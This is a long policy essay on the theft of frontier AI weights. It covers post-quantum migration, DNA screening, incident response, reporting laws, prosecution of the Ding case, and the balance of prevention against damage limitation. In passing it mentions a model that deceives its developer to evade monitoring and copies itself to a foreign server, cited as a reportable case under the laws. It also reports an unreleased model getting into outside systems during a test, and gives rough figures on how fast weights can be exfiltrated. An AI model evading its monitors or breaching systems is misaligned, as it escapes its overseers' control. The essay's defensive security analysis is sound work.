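A pause makes some sense if a breach of the labs is likely. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Ideas are harder to guard than weights, but a spy can't steal a discovery nobody has made, and a few months' delay gives everyone more time to upgrade their encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of decisions about code-breaking research.

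The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser disagrees with slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with governments and careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use. But she argues that people trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, others may find them first and have no reason to warn anyone. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in calling for more cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

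Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied some evidence for it by finding weaknesses independently of each other. They didn't say in their statement whether they found the same ones, and two American labs with similar models and similar staff are not a random sample of the world's researchers. Still, it would be surprising if the third or fourth lab to build such a model found nothing. One of the sources in the Reuters story said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and the lag in cryptography is about the same as the general lag, the pause has used up most of the lead.

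Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, and failed. That precedent is a little less discouraging for a pause in 2026, because the pause only has to last until enough systems have new encryption. In the 1990s, the government wanted to keep a published technology from ever spreading. But switching enough systems to new encryption could take a decade, and a pause that long would have to hold in countries that never agreed to it.

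The 2017 case is also relevant to how far to trust the NSA with a first look, because the agency had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the labs found, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

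### Why recorded traffic cannot be protected later

When two computers agree on a key, an eavesdropper can save the public numbers they exchange and the encrypted messages that follow. If someone later finds a practical way to work backwards from those numbers, the eavesdropper can recover the key and read the saved messages. A website can switch to better encryption before then, but that protects only its future messages. The eavesdropper still has the old ones in their old encryption, and the website can't get them back, just as a developer can't get back a stolen copy of a model. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

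Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, are in a better position. A forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts signatures of that kind, so a company that switches its systems before the attack becomes practical loses little. That may be why a US executive order from June 2026 sets different deadlines. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have to protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030, their signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. (Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.)

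How much an organisation loses depends on when it switches encryption and how long its messages have to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on today's encryption becomes practical at the end of 2031, and that an eavesdropper is recording all the organisation's traffic. The table shows how much of the traffic sent from the start of 2027 the eavesdropper could read while it still had to be secret.

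| Messages must stay secret for | Switch by mid-2027 | Switch by the end of 2030 | Switch by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None | 5 years of traffic |
| 10 years | 6 months of traffic | 4 years of traffic | 9 years of traffic |

An online shop can wait until 2030 to switch to post-quantum encryption without much harm, because few people will care in 2032 about purchases made in 2029. For a hospital or an embassy, each month of delay exposes another month of messages to later decryption. In 2023 the NSA warned that such decryption could be particularly devastating for information that must stay secret for a long time. Under the table's assumptions, if someone recorded a message between 2022 and 2026 that must stay secret for ten years, it can no longer be protected unless the sender used post-quantum encryption.

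Few organisations can move as fast as the two labs plan to. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the NSA's statement that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old methods, and some equipment can't be updated. According to Otto, the steps the NSA now wants include making an inventory of the algorithms in use and sorting out such equipment. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take a measured approach.

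Organisations can migrate now only because NIST prepared for a different threat, quantum computers. It began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. If it had waited for proof that the old methods were failing, organisations would have had nothing to switch to in December 2026. The new methods may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's separate papers describe a theoretical attack on some of them, though Goldwasser points out that it would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources. A sensible organisation would therefore use this migration to make its encryption easy to replace, so that the next migration is faster.

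### Preparing for biological threats

DNA synthesis screening applies the same principle to biology. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate laboratory. This works whether the customer's instructions came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook.

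Companies that already screen DNA orders can improve their screening quickly. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled the sequences on screening lists. Existing screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers privately and published only after most had upgraded. The improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. The researchers also left sensitive details out of the paper and let an outside organisation decide which scientists could see them. This process resembled a well-handled disclosure of a software vulnerability, and it suggests that even short biological buffers can sometimes be useful.

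Coverage is a bigger problem, because most countries don't require companies to screen orders. When Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 sent them. Patching a computer makes it at least somewhat safer even if its neighbours lack the patch, but a DNA company's screening doesn't help if the customer can order from a careless company instead. If each of 38 companies had an independent 90% chance of stopping a dangerous order, the chance that all 38 would stop it would be under 2%. But a customer who tried them all would be refused many times, so the companies could do much better by reporting suspicious orders to each other or to the police.

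| Preparation | Lead time | Whom or what it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Often weeks to write, then weeks or years until everyone installs it | Every computer that installs it | Unsupported equipment, and attacks that use stolen passwords |
| Post-quantum cryptography | 8 years to produce the first standards; about 6 months for the labs' own systems, up to 20 years or more for some governments' | Messages sent after the switch | Traffic that someone has already recorded |
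| DNA synthesis screening | Months to improve where it exists; years to make it universal | Everyone, if nearly all suppliers take part | Suppliers that don't screen, and laboratories that make their own DNA |
| Vaccine for a new virus | Almost 11 months for the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine | People who get a dose | Everyone who falls ill before then |
| Masks, clean indoor air and disease monitoring | Years to build up | People exposed to many kinds of airborne disease, including unknown ones | Diseases that spread in other ways |

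The Covid-19 figure runs from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to December, when Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine. Most of the world waited much longer for doses. Even 11 months is longer than open-weight models typically took to catch up, so a country that starts work on a vaccine when it learns of a dangerous new capability can't count on finishing in time. It may also not know which virus to prepare for.

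Ventilation and stocks of good masks avoid that second problem because they work against almost any airborne disease. They are the closest biological equivalent to post-quantum cryptography, which people can also build for one threat and later need for another. They are expensive and have no visible benefit in a year without an epidemic, but a health ministry could start on them now, without knowing whether anyone has stolen a model.

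## What should a lab and a government do when they suspect a leak?

A lab that suspects a leak has to act before it knows whether one happened. It may have found a strange login on a server that holds model weights, or learned that an employee copied files to a personal account. Proof can take months, and a stolen model loses much of its scarcity value within four to eight months. The lab and its government therefore need to settle in advance how much evidence each step requires, from very little for steps that are easy, private and reversible to a lot for public accusations.

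The sequence below adapts ordinary incident response and counter-intelligence practice to a theft that nobody can reverse.

| When | Who acts | What they do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | The lab's security team | Save the logs, stop or slow traffic leaving the weight servers, replace secrets | A credible alarm |
| First days | The lab's executives and lawyers | Tell a government contact, and work out which legal deadlines apply | Signs that someone without permission reached the weights |
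| First weeks | The lab's researchers, with government analysts | Assess what a thief could do, and warn people who can prepare | The same signs, without proof of copying |
| Following months | Investigators, prosecutors, and the departments that run sanctions and export controls | Identify the holder, watch for use of the model, and bring charges or restrictions | Evidence against a particular person or organisation |

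### The first hours

The security team must first preserve evidence. Many companies delete logs automatically after 90 days, so each day of delay loses the oldest day of logs. The team should suspend deletion and copy the logs to a system the intruder can't reach. The team should also leave suspect machines switched on, because cutting the power erases their memory, which may contain the intruder's tools.

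In espionage cases, investigators often watch an intruder quietly for a while so that they can find every route in and close them all together. This can conflict with stopping the copying. With model weights, how much is lost during that time depends on how fast the intruder is copying. By Brown and colleagues' estimates, an intruder would copy about 1% of the model in two days if they could hide data only in text, and more than half if they could also use pictures.

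If a lab doesn't know how fast the intruder is copying model weights, it should immediately cut outgoing traffic from the servers that store them and monitor the intruder elsewhere on the network. This may interrupt a service with millions of users, so the engineer on duty needs authority to cut the traffic without waiting for an executive's approval.

The lab then replaces every password, key and certificate that the intruder could have read. An intruder who is still inside can read the new ones too, so the team should issue them from a clean machine after closing the routes it knows about. Staff should discuss the response by phone or on a separate system, because the intruder may be able to read internal messages. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 had access to its internal messaging.

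### How much a clean search proves

The first search may well find no sign of copying, and managers will want to treat that as good news. How good it is depends on how much of the intrusion the logs cover. Suppose an intruder was present for 400 days, about the average for BRICKSTORM intruders, and the lab has logs for 90. Before searching, investigators put the chance of theft at 40%. If the copying was equally likely to happen at any time, and the logs show it whenever they cover it, a search would still miss 77.5% of real thefts. After a clean search, the chance of theft is

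0.4 × 0.775 ÷ (0.4 × 0.775 + 0.6) ≈ 34%.

The search has barely changed the probability that a theft occurred. With logs for all 400 days and a 95% chance of spotting a theft, a search that found nothing would lower that probability to about 3%.

At a 34% chance of theft, the lab should make most of its preparations as if the theft were certain. If warning software makers does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units after a real theft, the warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 5%.

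US military analysts took a similar approach after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied classified files from the NSA in 2013. They assumed Snowden had taken every file he touched, which led to a widely quoted total of 1.7 million documents. Snowden's supporters called that number inflated, and it may well have been. But for officials deciding which operations were still safe, overestimating the loss was less dangerous than underestimating it.

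### Assessing the damage

After a compromise, intelligence agencies carry out a damage assessment to work out what the opponent could have learned, what the opponent can do with that knowledge, and which of their own activities and sources they can no longer trust. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. The CIA's damage assessment found that the agency had given American leaders reports from sources that it knew or suspected were controlled by Moscow.

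A lab should also check what it can still trust. An intruder who could read the weights may have been able to change them, so the lab should compare its working copy with an earlier record. It then has to answer several questions about the stolen one:

- Which version did the thief get? Labs may keep a version without refusals for internal tests, and whoever steals that one doesn't need to fine-tune it.
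- Did the thief also get the software that runs the model, or research notes that would help improve it?
- What can the model do once someone removes its safeguards?
- Who is likely to have it, and do they have the chips and expertise to use it?
- How soon will an open-weight model match it?

The lab can answer the third question by experiment, because it still has the same weights as the thief. It can also use them to decide which repairs are most urgent. Suppose the model finds a certain browser flaw in 30% of its attempts. A thief who runs the model ten times has a 97% chance of finding it. For a flaw that the model finds in 1% of attempts, the chance is about 10%. The lab could therefore run its own copy repeatedly on important software and tell the developers first about the flaws it finds most often.

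The assessment should end with a list of people to warn and a date for each warning. If the model is good at software attacks, browser makers would be near the top of the list. If it is good at virology, the lab would start with health agencies and DNA synthesis companies. If the thief took only a training method, outsiders may be unable to prepare in any useful way, and the lab's main task is to revise its estimate of how soon competitors will catch up.

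### Whom a lab has to tell

Three sets of rules deal specifically with serious incidents at AI developers: the California Legislature's 2025 *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

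New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU Code is voluntary. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as a tool to help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act (*EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
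|---|---|---|---|
| Which thefts of weights a developer must report | Those that result in "death or bodily injury" | The same | A "serious cybersecurity breach", including exfiltration of weights |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it happened | 5 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |
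| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
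| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers | None in the Code itself |
| Must a developer report a silent theft? | No | No | Probably |

### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

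If a spy copies a lab's weights and the lab finds out before anyone is visibly harmed, neither state law requires the lab to report the theft. The 24-hour rule doesn't require it either, at least on a literal reading. That rule applies to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone.

A lab might not have to report the theft even after a disaster. Suppose criminals use the stolen model in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage but injures no one. Both laws separately cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion of property damage. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and here the criminals are directing it. Even if the attack killed someone, the lab would need to find out that its stolen model was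 responsible before it could report the death, and it can't see what the thief does with the copy.

The laws are stricter about a model that misbehaves on its own. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. A lab might therefore have to report that a model tricked its monitors and copied itself to a foreign server, but not that a spy copied it there.

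New York nearly had a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an earlier version of the law required developers to report theft or accidental release of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a dangerous model would probably have met that test. The final law dropped this requirement, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new office may impose additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to restore the duty without passing another law.

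The EU Code lists exfiltration of weights as a reportable breach, defines it to include copying by an "unauthorised actor", and doesn't require an injury. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also reads the Code as covering theft. There are two reasons to doubt that theft must be reported. First, the duty applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and a copied file has arguably not led to anything. Second, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which overrides the Code's wording where they conflict, concerns harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment.

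Latham & Watkins noted that the Code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. But the Code defines theft by an outsider so carefully that it would be odd for it to exempt ordinary cases. If it does cover them, an American lab that signed the Code would have to report such a theft to Brussels, though neither state law would require the lab to report it at home.

Staff may be able to report a leak even when their employer doesn't have to. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell California's Attorney General or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Both laws also forbid developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a lab that knew about a theft could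 stay silent but would risk breaking the law if it claimed its security was strong.

California's first annual summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no thefts, that will be very weak evidence that none occurred.

Congress could close the gap with one federal rule, since both state laws let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard that is equivalent or stricter. IAPS, a US think tank, discusses the pending Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 as a response to distillation, so the Act may not require anyone to report copied weights. IAPS has also proposed a common standard, covering SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code, for reporting the risks of models that labs use internally. Legislators could reasonably add theft to such a standard, because outsiders are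 least likely to notice the theft of internal models.

### Finding out who has the copy

Investigators can trace the servers an intruder used, compare the intruder's tools with those from earlier attacks and question employees. If the lab obtains the leaked model, a forensic watermark may show which copy it came from. Intelligence agencies may learn more from their own spying, but often can't reveal how they learned it.

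After the theft, the lab and the government should also watch for signs that someone is using the stolen model. A criminal may offer it for sale, or an attack may exploit flaws that the lab's own copy finds easily. A competitor's model may suddenly improve, or give answers that resemble the stolen model's. None of these signs proves much alone. Distillation can also make one model resemble another, so a lab may accuse a competitor of stealing weights when the competitor instead trained its model on answers collected through thousands of purchased accounts.

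### Denying a thief chips, customers and money

The US Commerce Department can restrict exports of advanced technology to named organisations. One set of restrictions, according to CyberScoop, aimed partly to keep the Chinese government from getting high-performance computers for military AI. Such controls limit what the thief can buy later but don't affect the chips it already owns, so they help only if they were in force well before the theft. Even then they would hardly hinder a gang, which could run a large stolen model on about 32 chips.

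Cloud companies could check who rents their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. But someone running a stolen model on 32 chips looks much like any other small business customer. The provider can't rely on the stolen file's digital fingerprint to find it either, because changing one weight changes the fingerprint. Identity checks may catch a careless criminal, but a state can avoid them by using a front company or its own machines.

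If the thief publishes the weights, hosting sites can limit their spread, but only for a short time. Downloading one terabyte over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 2.2 hours, so a site that removes the file within an hour would stop most home users from getting a complete copy. Takedown notices sent days later, as in the Claude Code case, mainly make the copies harder to find.

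Sanctions work on people who want American money or business. The US Treasury can freeze a target's property in the United States, as it did with Shanghai Heiying, a company that had employed hackers backed by China. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, also provides for sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the law's first use, in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies. An intelligence service that keeps a stolen model for itself has little to fear from either kind of sanction.

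### What prosecution achieved in the Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the files were blueprints for chips meant to give Google an edge over its cloud rivals. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

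| Date | Event | Months since the copying began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts copying files | 0 |
| April 2023 | The main period of copying ends | 11 |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to his own computer and resigns | 19 |
| March 2024 | The FBI arrests Ding, and a grand jury indicts him | 22 |
| January 2026 | A jury finds Ding guilty on 14 counts | 44 |
| August 2026 | A judge throws out seven of them | 51 |
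| October 2026 | The US sanctions five Chinese entities | 53 |

Google might have discovered Ding's full theft while he still worked there if it had treated the first suspicious uploads it noticed as a theft and immediately searched older records. According to the indictment, Google noticed some new uploads in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material. He didn't mention the hundreds of files he had copied earlier. After signing it, and less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

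The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret verdicts but acquitted him of economic espionage, ruling that there was too little evidence that he knew or intended the theft would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That such a theft went on for 11 months at one of the world's largest technology companies raises doubts about its security. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

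Ding's conviction can't recover the secrets. A court can send him to prison for up to ten years on each remaining count, and investigators can seize his computers, but neither can prove that no other copy exists or make anyone forget what they read. The verdict also came 44 months after the first copying. Chip and data-centre designs may still be useful after that long, but open-weight models would have overtaken a stolen model years earlier.

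Prosecution probably does more to prevent the next theft. The prison time Ding faces is likely to deter an engineer with a home and family in California much more than it deters a foreign intelligence officer who never visits the United States.

The sanctions of October 2026 may deter investors too (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They cover Ding's company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships, and forbid Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The State Department didn't have to prove that the Chinese government was involved, something the prosecutors had failed to do. An investment firm that depends on American money now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

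### Whether to warn the public

A public warning lets every potential target prepare. But other criminals and spies learn that a copy of the model exists outside the lab, where it may be easier to buy or steal, and the thief learns that the lab has noticed.

Suppose a stolen model would do 10 units of harm a month for six months. A private warning to a few hundred important organisations prevents 15% of the harm, leaving 51 units. A public warning prevents 40%, leaving 36, but it may also help a second group get the model and do as much harm as the first. If the probability of that is q, the expected harm after a public warning is 36 × (1 + q), which is less than 51 if q is below about 42%.

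If an intelligence service has the model, q is probably low, because the service will guard its copy. If a criminal has it, q may be high, but partly because the criminal is already looking for buyers. The 40% figure is the doubtful one. Many organisations ignored the warnings about EternalBlue in 2017, and people can't do much with a warning that gives them nothing to install or change.

Defenders mostly need to know what attackers may be able to do and when. A lab can tell them this without explaining how the thief got in. It could send fixes to software makers and announce that attackers may already have a model comparable to its own. That announcement would be vaguer than admitting a theft, but more urgent than the routine "critical" label Microsoft put on its EternalBlue patch.

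A sensible default would be for the lab to tell the government within a day, the most important defenders within weeks, and the public when the main repairs are ready or open models catch up, whichever comes first. If the weights are already circulating online, there is no secret left to protect, so the lab should warn everyone at once. The lab shouldn't make this decision alone, because silence also protects its reputation.

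### Who would decide

The lab's executives would make most of the early decisions, since they might be the only people who knew. In the United States, the FBI would then investigate, CISA could warn the operators of important systems, and the Justice, State, Treasury and Commerce departments would each control one of the later responses. None of them is clearly responsible for the whole response to a stolen model. Under the state laws, the lab would report to an emergency-services office in California and a financial regulator in New York, which may pass the reports to the federal government but don't have to.

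Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, set out four ways to oversee security at AI developers. The strictest would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, compulsory incident reports and the power to suspend operations. The loosest would rely on voluntary cooperation, including shared intelligence. Mitch and colleagues expected the strictest version to give the best protection and impose the heaviest burden on companies. They were mainly concerned with preventing theft, but the institute could also coordinate the response to a theft. At present a lab would have to call several agencies, which might disagree.

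In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through simulated security incidents involving AI systems. It published a guide to voluntary information-sharing in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published the results of a joint government and industry exercise about stolen frontier weights.

Such an exercise should begin with an ambiguous alarm and incomplete logs, because a real theft probably would. The organisers could measure how long the lab takes to cut outgoing traffic, reach an official with authority to act, and report the first serious flaw to the company that can fix it.

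## How should effort be divided between prevention and damage limitation?

A lab or a government can put effort into keeping thieves out or into limiting what they can do after a theft. People disagree about how to divide that effort mainly because they disagree about how far security can lower the chance of theft by a determined state, and about how much of the damage anyone could still avoid after a theft.

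### Probability times damage

A simple way to compare the two is to multiply the probability of a theft by the damage it would do:

expected loss = probability × damage.

With the illustrative 54% chance that at least one of five labs loses its weights within three years, and damage of 100 units if that happens, the expected loss is 54 units. Suppose better security would cut the probability to 40%, and defensive work, such as repairing software, would cut the damage by 30%.

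| Measures | Probability | Damage | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 100 | 54 | 0 |
| Better security | 40% | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Defensive work | 54% | 70 | 37.8 | 16.2 |
| Both | 40% | 70 | 28 | 26 |

Better security alone saves 14 units and defensive work alone saves 16.2, but doing both saves 26 rather than the combined 30.2. Once security is better, defensive work saves only 12 units because there are fewer thefts whose damage it can reduce. Likewise, better security saves only 9.8 units if each theft does less damage. Halving the probability of theft and halving the damage each halve the loss, so a planner should start with whichever takes less effort to halve.

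Timing can reverse this result. Suppose the defensive work takes 18 months and then cuts the damage from any later theft by 60%. At a steady yearly risk, about 32 of the 54 percentage points fall in the first 18 months and 22 in the next 18. Suppose also that better security still lowers the total to 40%, but mostly by slowing thieves down, so that only 10 points fall in the first 18 months and 30 in the next 18.

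| Measures | Theft in first 18 months | Theft in second 18 months | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 22% | 54 | 0 |
| Better security | 10% | 30% | 40 | 14 |
| Defensive work | 32% | 22% | 40.8 | 13.2 |
| Both | 10% | 30% | 22 | 32 |

Now the two measures save more together than the 27.2 units they save separately. Defensive work saves 13.2 units without the better security and 18 with it, because more thefts then come after the repairs. So even someone who thinks a state will eventually get in has a reason to pay for security that delays the break-in, provided defenders use the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

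The formula is much less helpful when nobody can limit the damage. If a model could help a small group start a pandemic that does 10,000 units of damage, and no defence would be available for years, defensive work saves nothing. Even security good enough to cut the probability of theft to 1% leaves an expected loss of 100, nearly twice the loss in the first example with no precautions. An average is also a poor guide to a disaster that happens once. An insurer can make up for a bad year in later ones, but a society might not recover from a loss of 10,000 units.

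### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

SL5, RAND's highest security level, is meant to stop a strong state's top-priority operation. RAND pictured this as roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by the state's power to intercept communications and protect its agents from the law.

Pessimists about prevention can cite the SolarWinds attack, which Sella Nevo of RAND described in a podcast episode published by Rodriguez and Harris. Hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the updates of a widely used program. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 for further intrusion, including the Pentagon, Microsoft and the security company FireEye. They went undetected for about 14 months. Nevo thought AI infrastructure was even less secure than most software, partly because the industry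 is in such a hurry. China also requires researchers to report newly found flaws to its government, and Nevo said the government passes them to its hacking units.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage takes seriously, but rejects, the view that if a state will get in whatever a lab does, the lab might do better to spend its effort on the aftermath. The strictest security rules could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect, because a lab that slowed its research by half would fall behind its competitors, and researchers who found the rules unbearable could join one of them.

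Brundage would protect less, but very well, giving up on guarding most algorithmic insights and concentrating on weights, which are large and which hardly anyone needs to handle directly. Brundage imagines data centres that release weights only when several parties agree, and where equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data. Governments could share the cost by funding confidential computing and free, well-documented software for giving staff secure access to a model. These measures would apply only to the most important models.

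Brundage argues that strong security can work, citing nuclear weapons and the private keys at the root of the web's security, which would be worth billions to a thief. But the owner of a root key can keep it offline in a vault and rarely use it, while a popular model's weights must be in use on many chips all day. The comparison fits an unreleased model better, because only the lab's staff use it.

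Brundage also noted that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around $1 billion, and expected single training runs to cost more than that soon. Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building one. That gets harder as models become more expensive to build, because a thief saves more by stealing them.

"State-proof" security is a matter of degree, though both sides sometimes argue as if it either existed or didn't. Suppose a lab had an 80% chance of holding off a top-priority state operation for two years, which would be a great achievement. A state that kept up such an operation for three years would still have a 28% chance of success. If it targeted five equally secure labs at once for three years, the chance of at least one theft would be 81%. But even the strongest states can mount only a few such operations, so strong security at every lab would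 force them to choose which labs to target.

No lab was close to SL5 in May 2025, when Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart's task force of about 40 people from across the industry wants to give American labs the option of SL5 by 2028. It was still unclear whether a lab at SL5 could serve customers at all. Thiergart thought the work was about three years late, but was confident it could at least make attacks much more expensive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy changes, quotes RAND's earlier judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from national security agencies.

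Probably no lab can currently promise to stop a state's best effort. Security is still worthwhile because most attackers are weaker, and SL3 or SL4 can probably stop them.

### If open models will catch up anyway

Open-weight models were typically four to eight months behind closed ones in 2026, so some people doubt that heavy secrecy is worthwhile. A theft does less extra damage when the lag is shorter. If open models match a stolen model in three months instead of six, the thief's head start halves, and the amount worth spending to prevent the theft falls by roughly half too.

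This is a good argument against heavily guarding a model that open ones have already matched, or an idea that will be common knowledge in a few weeks. It is weaker for a lab's newest model, since defenders may need every month of the lag for repairs. Nevo also thought that stolen weights might put a country competing with others years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

Brundage separates whether particular weights are worth protecting from whether to develop ways to protect any weights at all. Some weights will always matter, such as those trained on very sensitive data. A lab that does no work on strong security because its current model will soon be obsolete won't have that security ready for a later model it badly needs to protect.

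The argument also assumes that open models will catch up in the skills that could be used to cause harm. If developers of open models filter dangerous biology out of the training data, and the filtering remains effective, their models could match closed ones at programming within months but stay behind in biology for years. A stolen closed model would then keep its advantage in biology, which is its most dangerous one.

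### Models too dangerous to lose

If nobody can limit the damage from a leak or guarantee security, a lab can eliminate its own contribution to the risk only by not training the model or by deleting it, because then there is nothing to steal.

As a rough test based on the formula, a model is worth training if its benefit exceeds the probability of theft times the damage a theft would cause. If the benefit is 500 units and the damage 10,000, the probability has to be below 5%. A lab would struggle to show that it is, because the chance of a skilled spy stealing the weights is very hard to measure.

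Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

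That is a serious objection to one lab stopping for good, but a lab that holds back still leaves thieves one fewer target. With four labs at risk instead of five, each with a 5% yearly chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft over three years falls from 54% to 46%. If a competitor builds an equally dangerous model six months later, defenders may have gained six months.

The rule is also hard to follow because labs can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber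 Threshold* (2026)). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack, by which time its weights already existed and could be stolen.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed an earlier check, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could usefully cover what would happen if the weights leaked the next day and who would be ready to respond.

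Delaying a release gives a lab time to improve its security, but if the model is already trained, a thief can still steal its weights during the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

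The easiest part of the rule is not keeping models whose theft would do too much damage. A lab can delete old internal models, and the versions without refusals that it made for testing, once its researchers have finished with them. This probably takes little time away from research and leaves less for a thief to find.

### Deterrence by sabotage

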